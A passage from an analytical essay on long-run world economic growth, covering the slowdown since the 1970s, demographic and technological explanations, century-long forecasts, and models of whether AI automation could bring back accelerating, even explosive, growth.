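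Growth per person slowed partly because the 1950s and 1960s were unusual. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war and adopting technology that the United States already had. As they caught up, they could grow only as fast as new technology allowed. Catch-up growth then moved to China, India and other poorer countries. In the 1960s world output grew at almost the same rate at PPP as at market exchange rates, so poorer countries as a group were growing no faster than rich ones. Between 2000 and 2019 growth was half a percentage point higher at PPP, because poorer countries were growing considerably faster than rich ones.

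Growth has weakened at the frontier. Jones dates the latest slowdown in the United States to around 2003. Annual growth in world output per person at market exchange rates, a measure that depends mostly on rich countries, was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2000–2024 than in 1960–1973. Poorer countries raised the later figure, so growth in rich countries probably fell by more.

The steady decline in population growth accounts for between a third and a half of the slowdown. Slower growth in output per person in the rich countries accounts for more than the rest, but faster catch-up growth in poorer countries has partly offset it. These shares come from arithmetic and don't fully separate causes. Slower population growth raises output per person by leaving more land and capital for each worker, but it also means fewer inventors later on.

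The demographic part of the slowdown will continue. World population grew by 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, compared with about 1.2% at the start of the century. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) projects 0.5% by 2046. If output per person kept growing by 2% a year, slower population growth alone would bring world economic growth down to about 2.5%.

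### Other explanations of the slowdown

The economist Robert Gordon explains the rise and slowdown in growth mainly by technology. He argues that electricity, the car, running water and modern medicine transformed life between about 1870 and 1970, and that nothing since has matched them. Some of these gains, such as bringing electricity to homes, can happen only once. *Draft for comment* summarises his outlook in his phrase, "the death of innovation, the end of growth." His explanation fits the timing of the 1970s slowdown better than the demographic one does. But it treats the great inventions as having run out by chance, so it gives little idea of whether another group of them will follow.

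Tyler Cowen also thinks that America used up its easy gains, in which he includes free land and clever children who had never been to school, but he expects the stagnation to end. His view and Gordon's can both explain the same past data, though they lead to opposite forecasts. Bloom and colleagues' finding that new ideas take more research effort each decade is compatible with either a long decline or a pause before some discovery makes ideas easy to find again.

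Dietrich Vollrath's explanation is closest to Jones's. In *Fully Grown* (2020), he argues that the slowdown in the United States is largely a result of success. Richer people chose smaller families, which slowed the growth of the workforce, and they spent more of their money on services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. On this view, better innovation policy would recover only part of the lost growth.

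These explanations can all be partly right. The end of catch-up growth in Western Europe and Japan and the end of the great inventions Gordon describes could account for much of the fall in the 1970s, while demography explains why total growth has not recovered since.

### What would have to change?

If the feedback loop produced the acceleration, the acceleration depended on more output leading to more people. That stopped being true, which is why von Foerster's population forecast failed. Extending the output curve past 1970 repeats his mistake unless the forecaster explains what would replace the missing population growth.

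The argument is only as strong as the evidence for the loop, which comes mostly from poor population data and a handful of isolated regions. If Garfinkel is right that industrialisation was a single transition with its own causes, there was no long acceleration for falling birth rates to end.

In this theory, growth will accelerate again only if research effort rises faster than ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, research effort must rise more than eightfold each time technology doubles.

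More human researchers would raise growth for a time. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work full-time in research, one or two in every thousand. Jones estimates that as China, India and other countries develop, the number could rise three- to sevenfold, adding perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to another 0.3 points. Gains of this size could offset much of the slowdown Jones expects, but they are one-off increases from a limited pool of people and would not make growth keep accelerating.

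For growth to accelerate again, extra output would have to lead to extra researchers, as it did when it fed more people. Birth rates now fall as incomes rise, so the remaining candidate is machines that can do the research themselves.

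## Is extrapolating the recent slowdown any safer?

Unless machines or something else can replace the missing researchers, it seems more natural to extend the last few decades than the long curve. Those decades support two different forecasts, which people often treat as one. One is that world output keeps growing at about today's rate, and the other is that the growth rate keeps falling.

Steady growth of 3% a year would make world output about 9 times larger in 2100 than in 2026. If growth fell evenly from 3% to 1% over the same period, output would be about 4 times larger. But in 2050, output would be only about 8% higher on the steady path, so it could take decades to find out which path the world is on.

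The figures since 1970 fit the steady forecast better. At PPP, growth was as fast in 2000–2019 as in 1970–1990, and the slower years since 2018 include the pandemic. At market exchange rates, growth slowed slightly in the 1990s and then stayed steady until 2019.

People who expect growth to keep falling therefore rely on the causes of the decline at least as much as on the trend. UC Santa Barbara's *Slowing Ahead* describes a paper by Matthew Burgess and colleagues, who expect a long slowdown in rich democracies. Burgess calls it inevitable and lists ageing populations, the shift from goods to services, slowing innovation and debt, though he says nobody can be sure what will happen. His reasons apply mainly to rich countries, not to those still catching up. He also points out that the last century of growth is the exception in the history of civilisation, while Christiano starts from the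 same fact and expects growth to speed up.

### Is peak growth behind us?

Vinding suspects that the highest growth rates the world will ever see are already in the past. His argument, quoted in the first comment under *Hyperbolic growth*, is that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, yet its annual growth rate has fallen from around 6% to around 3.5%. In earlier history, he argues, three doublings led to faster growth, "rare fluctuations aside," so this fall seems unprecedented. He thinks the case looks even stronger from 1955, because output has doubled about four times since then.

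Vinding has the number of doublings about right, since output at PPP grew nearly eightfold, or almost three doublings, between 1965 and 2025. But his 6% figure matches DeLong's preferred series, which allows for new kinds of goods. Without that allowance, growth has fallen by a third to just over two-fifths since the 1960s.

To test whether the slowdown is "unprecedented", we can compare each doubling since the year 1 with the one three places before it, using DeLong's ex-Nordhaus series and then World Bank figures at PPP. Every doubling completed by 1998 was quicker than the one three before it. The doubling that ended around 2018 took 20 years, the same as the one that ended in 1961. The current doubling will take about 23 years if growth stays at 3%, compared with 15 for the one that ended in 1976. Vinding is right that the list contains no earlier slowdown like this, although on this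 test the reversal is only now appearing. The ten completed doublings also make only three separate stretches of three, and the first is based on guesses about population.

The slowdown does have a precedent when measured in calendar years. A reader of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* asked why its graph left out periods when output fell. The medieval slump in DeLong's estimates was worse than today's slowdown and lasted nearly four times as long. But output fell by less than a third of a doubling, so the slump counts as a fluctuation under Vinding's test. The slump may also be largely a product of DeLong's formula.

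AI Impacts found a less dramatic precedent by extrapolating an accelerating trend from different points in history to see when growth would run away. Extrapolating from the years 0 to 500 gives a date somewhere between 1700 and 2000. From 500 to 1000, the date slipped to around 2100, and from 1300 to 1950 it was back in the late twentieth century. On these rough figures, growth fell behind the trend in the first millennium and later caught up.

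Vinding also points to Roodman's surprise test, where growth since 1980 has generally come out in lower and lower percentiles. But the curve predicts ever faster growth, so an economy growing at a constant 3% would also come out in lower and lower percentiles. The test therefore gives no reason to think growth will keep falling.

If Vinding's pattern continued, growth would halve with every three doublings of output, which corresponds to an exponent b of about −1/3 in the growth equation used earlier. Starting from 3% in 2026, growth would still be about 1.7% in 2100, and output would be about 5 times larger than in 2026. So even a forecaster who extends this slowdown should not expect stagnation this century.

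Vinding has other reasons to doubt an acceleration, mostly about technology. Improvement in the world's 500th-fastest supercomputer slowed after 2010, following almost two decades of exponential progress. Electric motors already convert about 90% of their energy into motion, so they cannot get much more efficient. But other technologies, such as heat pumps, have far more room to improve. A heat pump working across a 10°C difference could in theory deliver about thirty units of heat for each unit of electricity, while actual ones deliver around four. Vinding also wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, but it has since grown enormously.

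### Forty years against two thousand

Christiano claims in *Hyperbolic growth* that extending the long curve is the less speculative choice. This is reasonable when the alternative is a forecast that growth will keep falling. It is less convincing against a forecast of steady growth, which can draw on a century and a half of roughly constant growth in output per person in the leading economies. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record when forecasting the near future, because its data are better, and more to the long record when forecasting further ahead.

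We can also test simple versions of these forecasts against the past. The table compares three ways of predicting each doubling time from earlier ones. The first assumes that the next doubling takes as long as the last. The second assumes that it takes 55% as long, the average ratio in Christiano's list. The third assumes that the latest change repeats, so if one doubling took twice as long as the one before, the next will take twice as long again.

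| Doubling ended about | Years it took | Same as last | 55% of last | Latest change repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 41 | 90 | 50 | 43 |
| 1941 | 37 | 41 | 23 | 19 |
| 1961 | 20 | 37 | 20 | 33 |
| 1976 | 15 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 1998 | 23 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 2018 | 20 | 23 | 13 | 35 |

The early rows favor the 55% rule because its ratio comes from the same list. After 1976, the rule predicted that world output would double in 8 years, but it took 23. Extending the slowdown also failed. In 1998, a forecaster who expected the latest change to repeat would have predicted a doubling in 35 years, but it took 20 at PPP. At market exchange rates, the same method predicts 32 years, but the doubling took 24.

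Assuming that the next few decades will resemble the last few is usually right but occasionally very wrong. This assumption has worked best since the 1970s, but it would have missed two of the largest accelerations in the table, predicting 90 years for a doubling that took 41 and 37 years for one that took 20.

### Counting in years or in doublings

Christiano's comparison also assumes that a longer trend deserves more trust. How much longer one trend is than another depends on whether we count years or doublings. We can illustrate how much this matters with a simple rule, though the calculation doesn't estimate real probabilities.

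Suppose that a trend of age a will end within a further stretch t with probability t/(a + t), so that it has even odds of lasting as long again. We can apply this rule to the long acceleration as it stood in 1973 to estimate how likely it was to end by 2026. Counting in years from the year 1, the acceleration was 1,972 years old, so the chance that it would end in the next 53 years was about 3%. Counting in doublings of output, it was 7.9 doublings old and the world has since added about 2.4 more, so the chance was 23%.

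The slowdown is then evidence that the acceleration has ended. Suppose an ongoing acceleration pauses for this long one time in ten, a number chosen only for illustration, while one that has ended always produces a record like the one since 1973. The last column updates the starting probability with this evidence.

| Age of the acceleration counted in | Age in 1973 | Added by 2026 | Chance of ending by 2026 | Chance that it has ended, given the slowdown |
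|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the year 1 | 1,972 | 53 | 3% | 21% |
| Doublings since the year 1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 23% | 75% |
| Years since 10,000 BC | about 12,000 | 53 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Doublings since 10,000 BC | about 13 | 2.4 | 15% | 64% |

We should think the acceleration has probably only paused if we count in years, but that it is probably over if we count in doublings. This is awkward for Christiano, who recommends counting in doublings, because his contrast between forty years and the broad sweep of history is much more persuasive when we count in years.

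Doublings are the better unit if change depends on how much people produce and invent, as Hanson's growth modes assume. In a passage quoted by Cold Takes, Hanson notes that a mode with a two-year doubling time would be over in forty years even if it lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far. But years are the better unit for some causes of growth. Children take about two decades to grow up however rich the world is, so a slowdown caused by falling birth rates should last a certain number of years rather than a certain number of doublings.

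The same rule can be applied to the slowdown, where the choice between measuring in years and in doublings matters only if growth changes. Measured in years, the slowdown has even odds of lasting until 2079. Measured in doublings, it has even odds of lasting for another 2.4, which would take until about 2082 if growth stayed at 3%, or until about 2120 if growth slid to 1% by 2100 and stayed there.

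### A century ahead

Most official forecasts show growth slowing. Vinding cites an OECD review of long-range projections, which found that growth in output per person will probably keep declining in most countries over the coming decades. A report by the accounting firm PwC came to similar conclusions. The United Nations expects the population to peak, which also implies slower growth in total output.

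Davidson examined a number of papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assume technology will improve at a constant exponential rate. They also take the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from the United Nations. Their growth forecasts therefore follow largely from the assumption that technology will behave as it has recently, and provide little separate evidence that it will.

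To put a price on carbon emissions, a US government working group needed growth figures up to 2300. It assumed that growth in both output and population would fall in a straight line from 2100 and reach zero in 2300. A National Academies panel noted that the group gave no reason for this choice, according to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021).

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) take a more careful statistical approach in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*. They used income per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017 and filtered out movements shorter than about 14 years, such as booms and recessions. For a country with complete data, this reduces 118 yearly figures to about 17 numbers. In their model, countries share a common growth path, based on the average of the OECD countries, but each can drift away from it and slowly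 return.

The model predicts that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next hundred years, with a two-in-three chance of a rate between 1.1% and 3.0%. Over a century, income would roughly triple at the lower rate and grow 19-fold at the upper rate. If we apply these rates to 2026–2100 and add the United Nations' projected population growth, world output grows about 5-fold, with a range of about 3-fold to 11-fold. That range includes both the steady path (a 9-fold increase) and the falling path (a 4-fold increase).

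Forecasters have to decide for themselves whether the recent slowdown is a lasting change, because even a century of data from 113 countries contains very little information about how much the common growth rate drifts over time. Müller and colleagues had to make an assumption about this drift, and fitting the model to the data hardly changed it. When they assumed more drift, the slow growth of the OECD countries over the final 25 years counted for more, so the median forecast fell and the range widened. Assuming less drift raised the median and narrowed the range.

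Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, compared a statistical method with a survey of economists. They give a median of 2.1% a year for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. According to a university press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), this uncertainty means there is a more than 35% chance that emissions will exceed those in the most severe climate scenarios then available.

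All the economists in the survey thought it at least 90% likely that average growth per person up to 2100 would be below 5% a year. Davidson regards this as evidence against explosive growth, but with reservations. The economists rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10 on average. They saw growth figures for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration, and nobody asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. A long average can also hide a late acceleration. If income per person grew by 2% a year for eighty years and then by 30% a year for the last ten, the average would be only 4.8%.

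Rennert and colleagues did ask about extreme outcomes. In 2019 and 2020, they interviewed ten specialists in growth and macroeconomics for about two hours each, and tested them on questions with known answers to see how well they judged their own uncertainty. Most expected long-run growth in the OECD countries to be slower than over the past hundred years. Their combined forecast gave a 98% chance that long-run growth per person would be between −0.6% and 4.4% a year. They most often named rapid technological progress as a cause of high growth, and climate change, followed by world conflict, as a cause of low growth. The researchers excluded one expert whose answers allowed for events that would end civilisation, which the survey was not meant to cover.

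They then combined the survey with Müller and colleagues' model and removed some of the model's most extreme results, partly because no country has ever grown that fast or shrunk that much for so long. In the data they used, no country's income per person has grown by more than 3% a year for a whole century. Removing these results is sensible for pricing carbon, but it means the forecast cannot count as evidence against an unprecedented acceleration. World output was growing by about 0.6% a year in the late eighteenth century, and a forecaster at that time who ruled out unprecedented growth would have ruled out the growth that took place in the twentieth century.

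Few long-range forecasts are old enough to check, and those that are have tended to be too high. Müller and colleagues refitted their model using only data up to 1977 and compared its predictions with what happened next. Relative to the common growth path, about half the countries fell in the bottom quarter of their predicted range, when only a quarter should have. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. The test is much weaker for the common path itself, because there are only six overlapping forecasts of it.

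Economists' own forecasts show a similar bias, at least in Japan. Morikawa (2020), in *Most long term growth forecasts by economics researchers biased upwards*, checked ten-year forecasts that academics and professional forecasters made in 2006 and 2007, and found that most were too high. The following decade included the global financial crisis, so this one case cannot show that economists are always too optimistic. Still, these misses suggest that forecasting steady growth can also go wrong, and that forecasters have been slow to recognise slowdowns.

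### What ignorance and physical limits can tell us

Davidson offers an argument for people who trust none of the models. Growth rates have risen greatly over history, and without a good understanding of why, it would be strange to rule out another rise. About 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies is not enough evidence to rule one out. The simple rule from above gives a trend of that age a 38% chance of ending before 2100, but it doesn't predict whether growth would then rise or fall.

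This is a good argument against near-certainty, and it applies equally to people who are sure that growth will accelerate. Davidson considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. The argument doesn't give a probability for either, and it becomes weaker as we learn more about the causes of economic growth, including the role of population growth.

Davidson also describes a naive extrapolation of the long record, and its prediction has already failed. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so a naive forecaster would expect the next tenfold rise, to 30%, to take only decades. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years, and the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that pace, growth would have reached 30% by the middle of the twentieth century. In DeLong's series, sustained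 growth above 3% began only in the 1940s, which would move the predicted date to the 1980s.

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that steady growth cannot be permanent either. After 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. At the world's present growth rate of 3%, the economy would reach that size in about 5,500 years.

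Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode until it reaches some limit, or collapse in a catastrophe. He thinks most news and analysis ignores all three. Some readers objected that people could keep creating more value without using more material. He replies in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that it would take a far more radical transformation than anything in human history for one atom to support several of today's economies, though he does not call this strictly impossible. Energy limits could come sooner. He cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

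In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that other readers wondered why a limit thousands of years away should matter now. He answers that he tries to think like an observer billions of years old, to whom today's growth has only just begun. That is a good reason to call this period unusual, but it is weak evidence about the next few decades. If steady 3% growth had to end at a random moment in the next 5,500 years, the chance that it would end before 2100 would be about 1.3%.

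Faster growth would reach the limit much sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20 years.

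## Could AI bring the acceleration back?

If Kremer's theory is right, growth stopped accelerating when extra output stopped producing extra people. AI could restore a similar link. If machines could do the work of employees and researchers, a society could spend its output on more machines, and their ideas would raise output again. Davidson describes this as reversing the effect of the demographic transition, with AI systems taking the place of the additional children that richer societies no longer have.

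Economists call an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Factories are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them. Workers were also accumulable while food limited the population. Davidson dates the end of that period to about 1880 in developed countries.

### Labour that can be built

A small example shows why this property matters. Suppose an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines produces 100 units a year. Output equals the square root of the product of workers and machines, so doubling both doubles output, but doubling only the machines raises it by about 41%. People invest a fifth of output, building a machine takes one unit of output, and machines don't wear out.

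If the number of workers stays at 100, output rises by 10 units every year. That is 10% growth at first, but only 5% after ten years and 3.3% after twenty, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it.

If people can also build digital workers for one unit each, and they split their investment evenly between workers and machines, both stocks grow together. Output then grows by 10% a year for as long as the materials last, even without new technology.

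In the third version, the digital workers also do research. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy (a β of 3), doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology by about 26%. For simplicity, the last column applies the full increase immediately.

| Year | Workers fixed | Workers can be built | Built workers also do research |
|---|---|---|---|
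| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | 506 |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | 8,100 |
| 25 | 350 | 1,218 | 129,600 |

Growth in the last column starts at 13% a year, passes 30% in about year 17 and becomes infinite in year 30. It follows the hyperbolic equation from earlier, with b equal to one quarter.

### Automating production and automating research

Davidson took standard growth models and changed one feature, how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When this elasticity is below 1, a fixed number of workers limits output, however many machines they have. When it is above 1, adding machines alone can raise output without limit. These results are more complicated than a common summary of the theory, which is that automating production speeds growth up to some limit, while automating research can keep raising it.

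The table gives the results if ideas keep getting harder to find at the measured rate.

| Where machines can replace people | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | No lasting acceleration |
| Research only | A temporary boost, then slower growth |
| Production only | A jump, then further rises only if technology keeps improving |
| Both | Growth keeps accelerating |

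The second row is surprising because technology growth slows even though machines do all the research. If people still make all the goods, doubling the level of technology doubles output, which pays for twice as many research machines. But with a β of 3, keeping technology growing at the same rate takes eight times as many, so research falls further behind with each doubling.

Davidson still expects fully automated research to lead to explosive growth. The reply he finds most convincing is that working out how to automate a job is itself research, so machines that could do all research would soon automate production too. He also points out that ideas are easier to find in some fields than in others. For computer chips, β is about 0.2, so after a doubling of technology, 15% more researchers are enough to keep progress at the same rate. Davidson cites a similar figure for machine learning software.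 In these fields, automated research could speed itself up, and the many cheap AI systems it produced could then speed up growth in the rest of the economy.

In the third row, growth does hit a limit if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of output and better technology makes machines 1% more productive each year. With machines contributing 40% of output, as they do today, and a constant workforce, this adds about 0.7% a year to output. If machines take over all human work, it adds 9% a year, and growth stays at that rate. The increase is large because machines then help to produce more machines, and only land slows them down. In Robin Hanson's version of this model, which Davidson cites, computer productivity doubles every two years, and full automation raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

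Partial automation does much less. In one of Davidson's models, growth starts to accelerate without limit only when capital's share of income rises from about 40% to over 75%, in research as well as production. In another, acceleration depends on how fast machines take over new tasks. Davidson gives this model the most weight, and concludes that explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of work.

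### What would 30% growth take?

Erdil and Besiroglu derive a similar condition for the case where machines can do everything. Suppose the economy doubles its machines of every kind, including its digital workers. If that alone doubles output, and the additional research raises technology by 26%, output rises 2.5-fold in total. The economy can then more than double its machines in the next round, and growth accelerates. If land shortages meant that doubling all the machines raised output by only 50%, the total increase would be 1.9-fold and growth would not accelerate. Growth accelerates if doubling the machines alone raises output by more than about 60%, and most evidence for present-day economies puts the figure close to 100%.

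But if restoring the loop left growth at 3% at first, acceleration alone would take about 120 years to raise it to 30%. With a b of one quarter, output must grow 10,000-fold for growth to rise tenfold. Explosive growth this century therefore depends mostly on the initial jump in growth, which is larger the more workers each unit of investment can buy.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this jump with a model that has no technological progress. Using American figures for capital and labour, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

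cost of building a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. If they invest 20%, a digital worker must cost no more than about $15,000. That happens to be what Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it would cost at 2023 hardware prices, assuming that AI needs as much computation as the human brain, or about 10^15 operations a second.

The match is less close than it looks, because their $15,000 is roughly the cost per year, whereas the formula uses the cost of building a digital worker. On their assumptions, the chip alone would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $37,500 with three years of electricity. People would then have to invest between 23% and 38% of output. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If the economy lost 30% of its digital workers and other capital every year, the required investment would double, to between 47% and 76%.

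Cheaper hardware could easily make up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of the price of computation every two and a half years. At that rate, a digital worker would cost a sixteenth as much after ten years, and the required investment would fall to between 7% and 11% of output. But estimates of how much computation the brain does vary widely. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Physical work would also need robots, and a rush to build digital workers could push up the price of chips.

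A deeper problem with treating digital workers like extra people is that they don't consume. If the human population doubled and nothing else changed, world output might double, but it would be shared among twice as many people, so nobody would be richer. Digital workers' output would all have to go to the existing population, who may not want 1,000 times as much of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this would make explosive growth considerably harder if AI could not also speed up research. They answer that there is still plenty of room for growth, because raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply its output many times over without any new technology.

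### Tasks that machines can't do

The most serious economic objection to the idea that AI could bring the acceleration back is that some tasks will be hard to automate and will hold back the rest. This has already happened with farming in rich countries. Machines made food cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, so farming shrank to a small part of the economy. After that, even large improvements in farming hardly raised total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of spending. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe the tasks that hold back the whole as weak links.

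Imagine an economy with ten tasks, all needed in equal amounts, and ten workers on each. If machines take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, all 100 workers can move to the tenth. Output rises tenfold and then stops. In a real economy, people can partly make up for scarce things by using more of the plentiful ones. If people must still do a fraction f of tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the largest possible increase in output is

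(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The first column of results below is for tasks that cannot replace each other at all, as in the example. The other two columns come from Erdil and Besiroglu.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the bottom of the middle column pessimistic. Even an 8-fold increase would allow eight years of growth at 30%, and a 32-fold increase would allow thirteen. Weak links therefore limit how long explosive growth can last but do not necessarily prevent it.

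But these figures are maximums, because they assume that machines do the automated tasks in unlimited amounts and that displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining jobs. If the workers cannot move, the 8-fold increase falls to 2-fold and the 32-fold increase to about 3-fold. Computing power was also limited in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the hardware in the world could have run at most 100 million digital workers that year.

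Nobody has a good estimate of σ for this purpose either. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which suggest values between 0.45 and 0.87. With 10% of tasks left to people, the maximum increase is 66-fold if σ is 0.45 and about 49 million-fold if it is 0.87. Past substitution between machines and workers may also be a poor guide to substitution between, for example, surgery and software.

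The formula does show that the last tasks to be automated matter most. Suppose machines take over 1% of all tasks each year and σ is one third. Growth from automation is only 1.5% a year at first, 3% when half the tasks are automated, 15% when a tenth remain, and 30% when a twentieth remain. Several decades of modest growth would therefore be a poor guide to growth near the end. But if the last twentieth cannot be automated, growth from automation never exceeds 30%.

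Some tasks may stay with people because customers prefer it. Computers play better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. Davidson doubts that such preferences alone could prevent explosive growth, since any group without them could still grow explosively and would eventually dominate world output. He also thinks firms could reorganise their work to avoid tasks that machines do badly, which seems plausible for many office procedures but less so for childcare or nursing.

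The best-known low estimate of AI's effect is from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14% to get a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a technology that makes a few existing tasks cheaper. But it assumes AI will affect only a small share of tasks and leaves out automated research, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of AI that can replace most workers. The two sides disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon.

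### Training data and the last few tasks

Modern AI systems learn from data, but many jobs leave few records of how people do them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this obstacle in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, each task produces data as people or machines perform it, the data make machines better at that task, and better machines take over more of the work. Data from one task can also help with related ones.

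With a fixed stock of machines, automation is slow in the long run because the share of tasks left to people shrinks only as a power of time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and fell to 10% after ten years, it would reach 1% only after a hundred years. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but so inefficiently that hiring people would be cheaper.

The result changes when the economy can also build more machines. Output then becomes infinite by a finite date, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. This happens because more machines produce more data, which never wear out and allow more tasks to be automated. Weak links therefore only delay the explosion, because each is eventually automated.

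That conclusion depends on two strong assumptions: that enough data can make a machine good at any task, and that production needs only machines and labour, so no shortage of land or energy can slow growth. Even in the model, explosive growth need not make workers rich. In the fully automated economy, wages rise for a while and then stagnate, because machines keep taking over the tasks at which people were becoming more valuable.

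### Energy, investment and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and that built-up areas cover 1.5% of habitable land. If each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does today, output could grow about 67-fold before land ran out. At 30% growth a year, it would reach that limit in about sixteen years, so limits like these would shorten a growth explosion but wouldn't stop it from starting.

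Construction could be a tighter limit, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. No large economy has grown at 30% a year. China averaged about 9.5% a year for four decades, with single years around 15%, while it was copying existing technology. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that 15% peak is feasible when AI can help with the building, but a country building new kinds of factories would have no richer country to copy.

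They also allow for bottlenecks nobody has thought of. From the farming era on, growth rose about 30-fold before running into one new bottleneck, the limit on population growth. They use the previous section's simple rule for how long trends last to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold. They lower this figure after examining land, energy and capital individually, though that check would by definition miss an unforeseen bottleneck.

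Governments could also prevent explosive growth by restricting AI. Training the most capable systems takes huge amounts of computing power, which makes them easier to regulate than most software. Erdil and Besiroglu expect people to evade such controls, because the military and economic rewards would be so large and because training the same capabilities gets cheaper every year. They compare controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons, where treaties have slowed the spread but not stopped it. They also cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got round the bans, and industrial technology spread anyway.

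This example concerns one country trying to keep a technology from others, which differs from a government restricting AI at home. Regulators could also prevent explosive growth without stopping AI altogether. If automation would eventually raise output 10,000-fold but regulation or technical difficulty spread the increase over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, the fastest in history but well short of explosive.

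Unreliable AI could have much the same effect as regulation. If companies can't trust AI systems to do what they want, people will have to supervise the systems and make the important decisions. Those jobs become weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu think this makes it more plausible that as much as a quarter of tasks would stay with people, the case shown in the bottom row of the table above.

### How likely do they think it is?

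Davidson estimated a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter this century, and of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of 10% on the probability of explosive growth by 2100. His best guess, given elsewhere in the same report, is about 30%. He was writing in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and progress since then bears mainly on whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time.

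Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human work, arrives by 2100. They define the phrase as a probability between 33% and 66%. They also put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even in their introduction. Both statements can be true only if they think AGI is at least 75% likely to arrive by 2100.

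They also assess nine objections separately, giving five of them a 10–33% chance each of blocking explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land, slow automation, alignment failures, and statistics that miss the growth. They give the other four a 1–10% chance each. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each range.

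Their overall estimate is higher because they think the objections hold or fail together. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will help overcome most of the obstacles at once. This is a reasonable argument, but their estimate then depends heavily on how strongly the objections are linked, and they don't put a number on that. They also warn that all these models describe economies under conditions nobody has ever observed.

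### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were approaching such an explosion, other economic figures might change first. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived seven signs to look for and checked them against American data. He argues that even very fast progress in computing eventually stops affecting growth unless people can easily substitute what computers produce for other goods, which they can't do with food, for example.

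When machines can easily substitute for workers, the effects build up slowly at first and then very quickly. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the workforce is constant, machines become 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Output grows unremarkably for decades, but after about 70 years its growth rate becomes extremely high. Nearly all income goes to capital, yet wages also soar, unlike in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Nordhaus assumes machines never fully take over workers' tasks, so the growing stock of capital keeps making each worker more valuable.

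| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods with falling prices | It shifted slightly the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It declined slightly between 1949 and 2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
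| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
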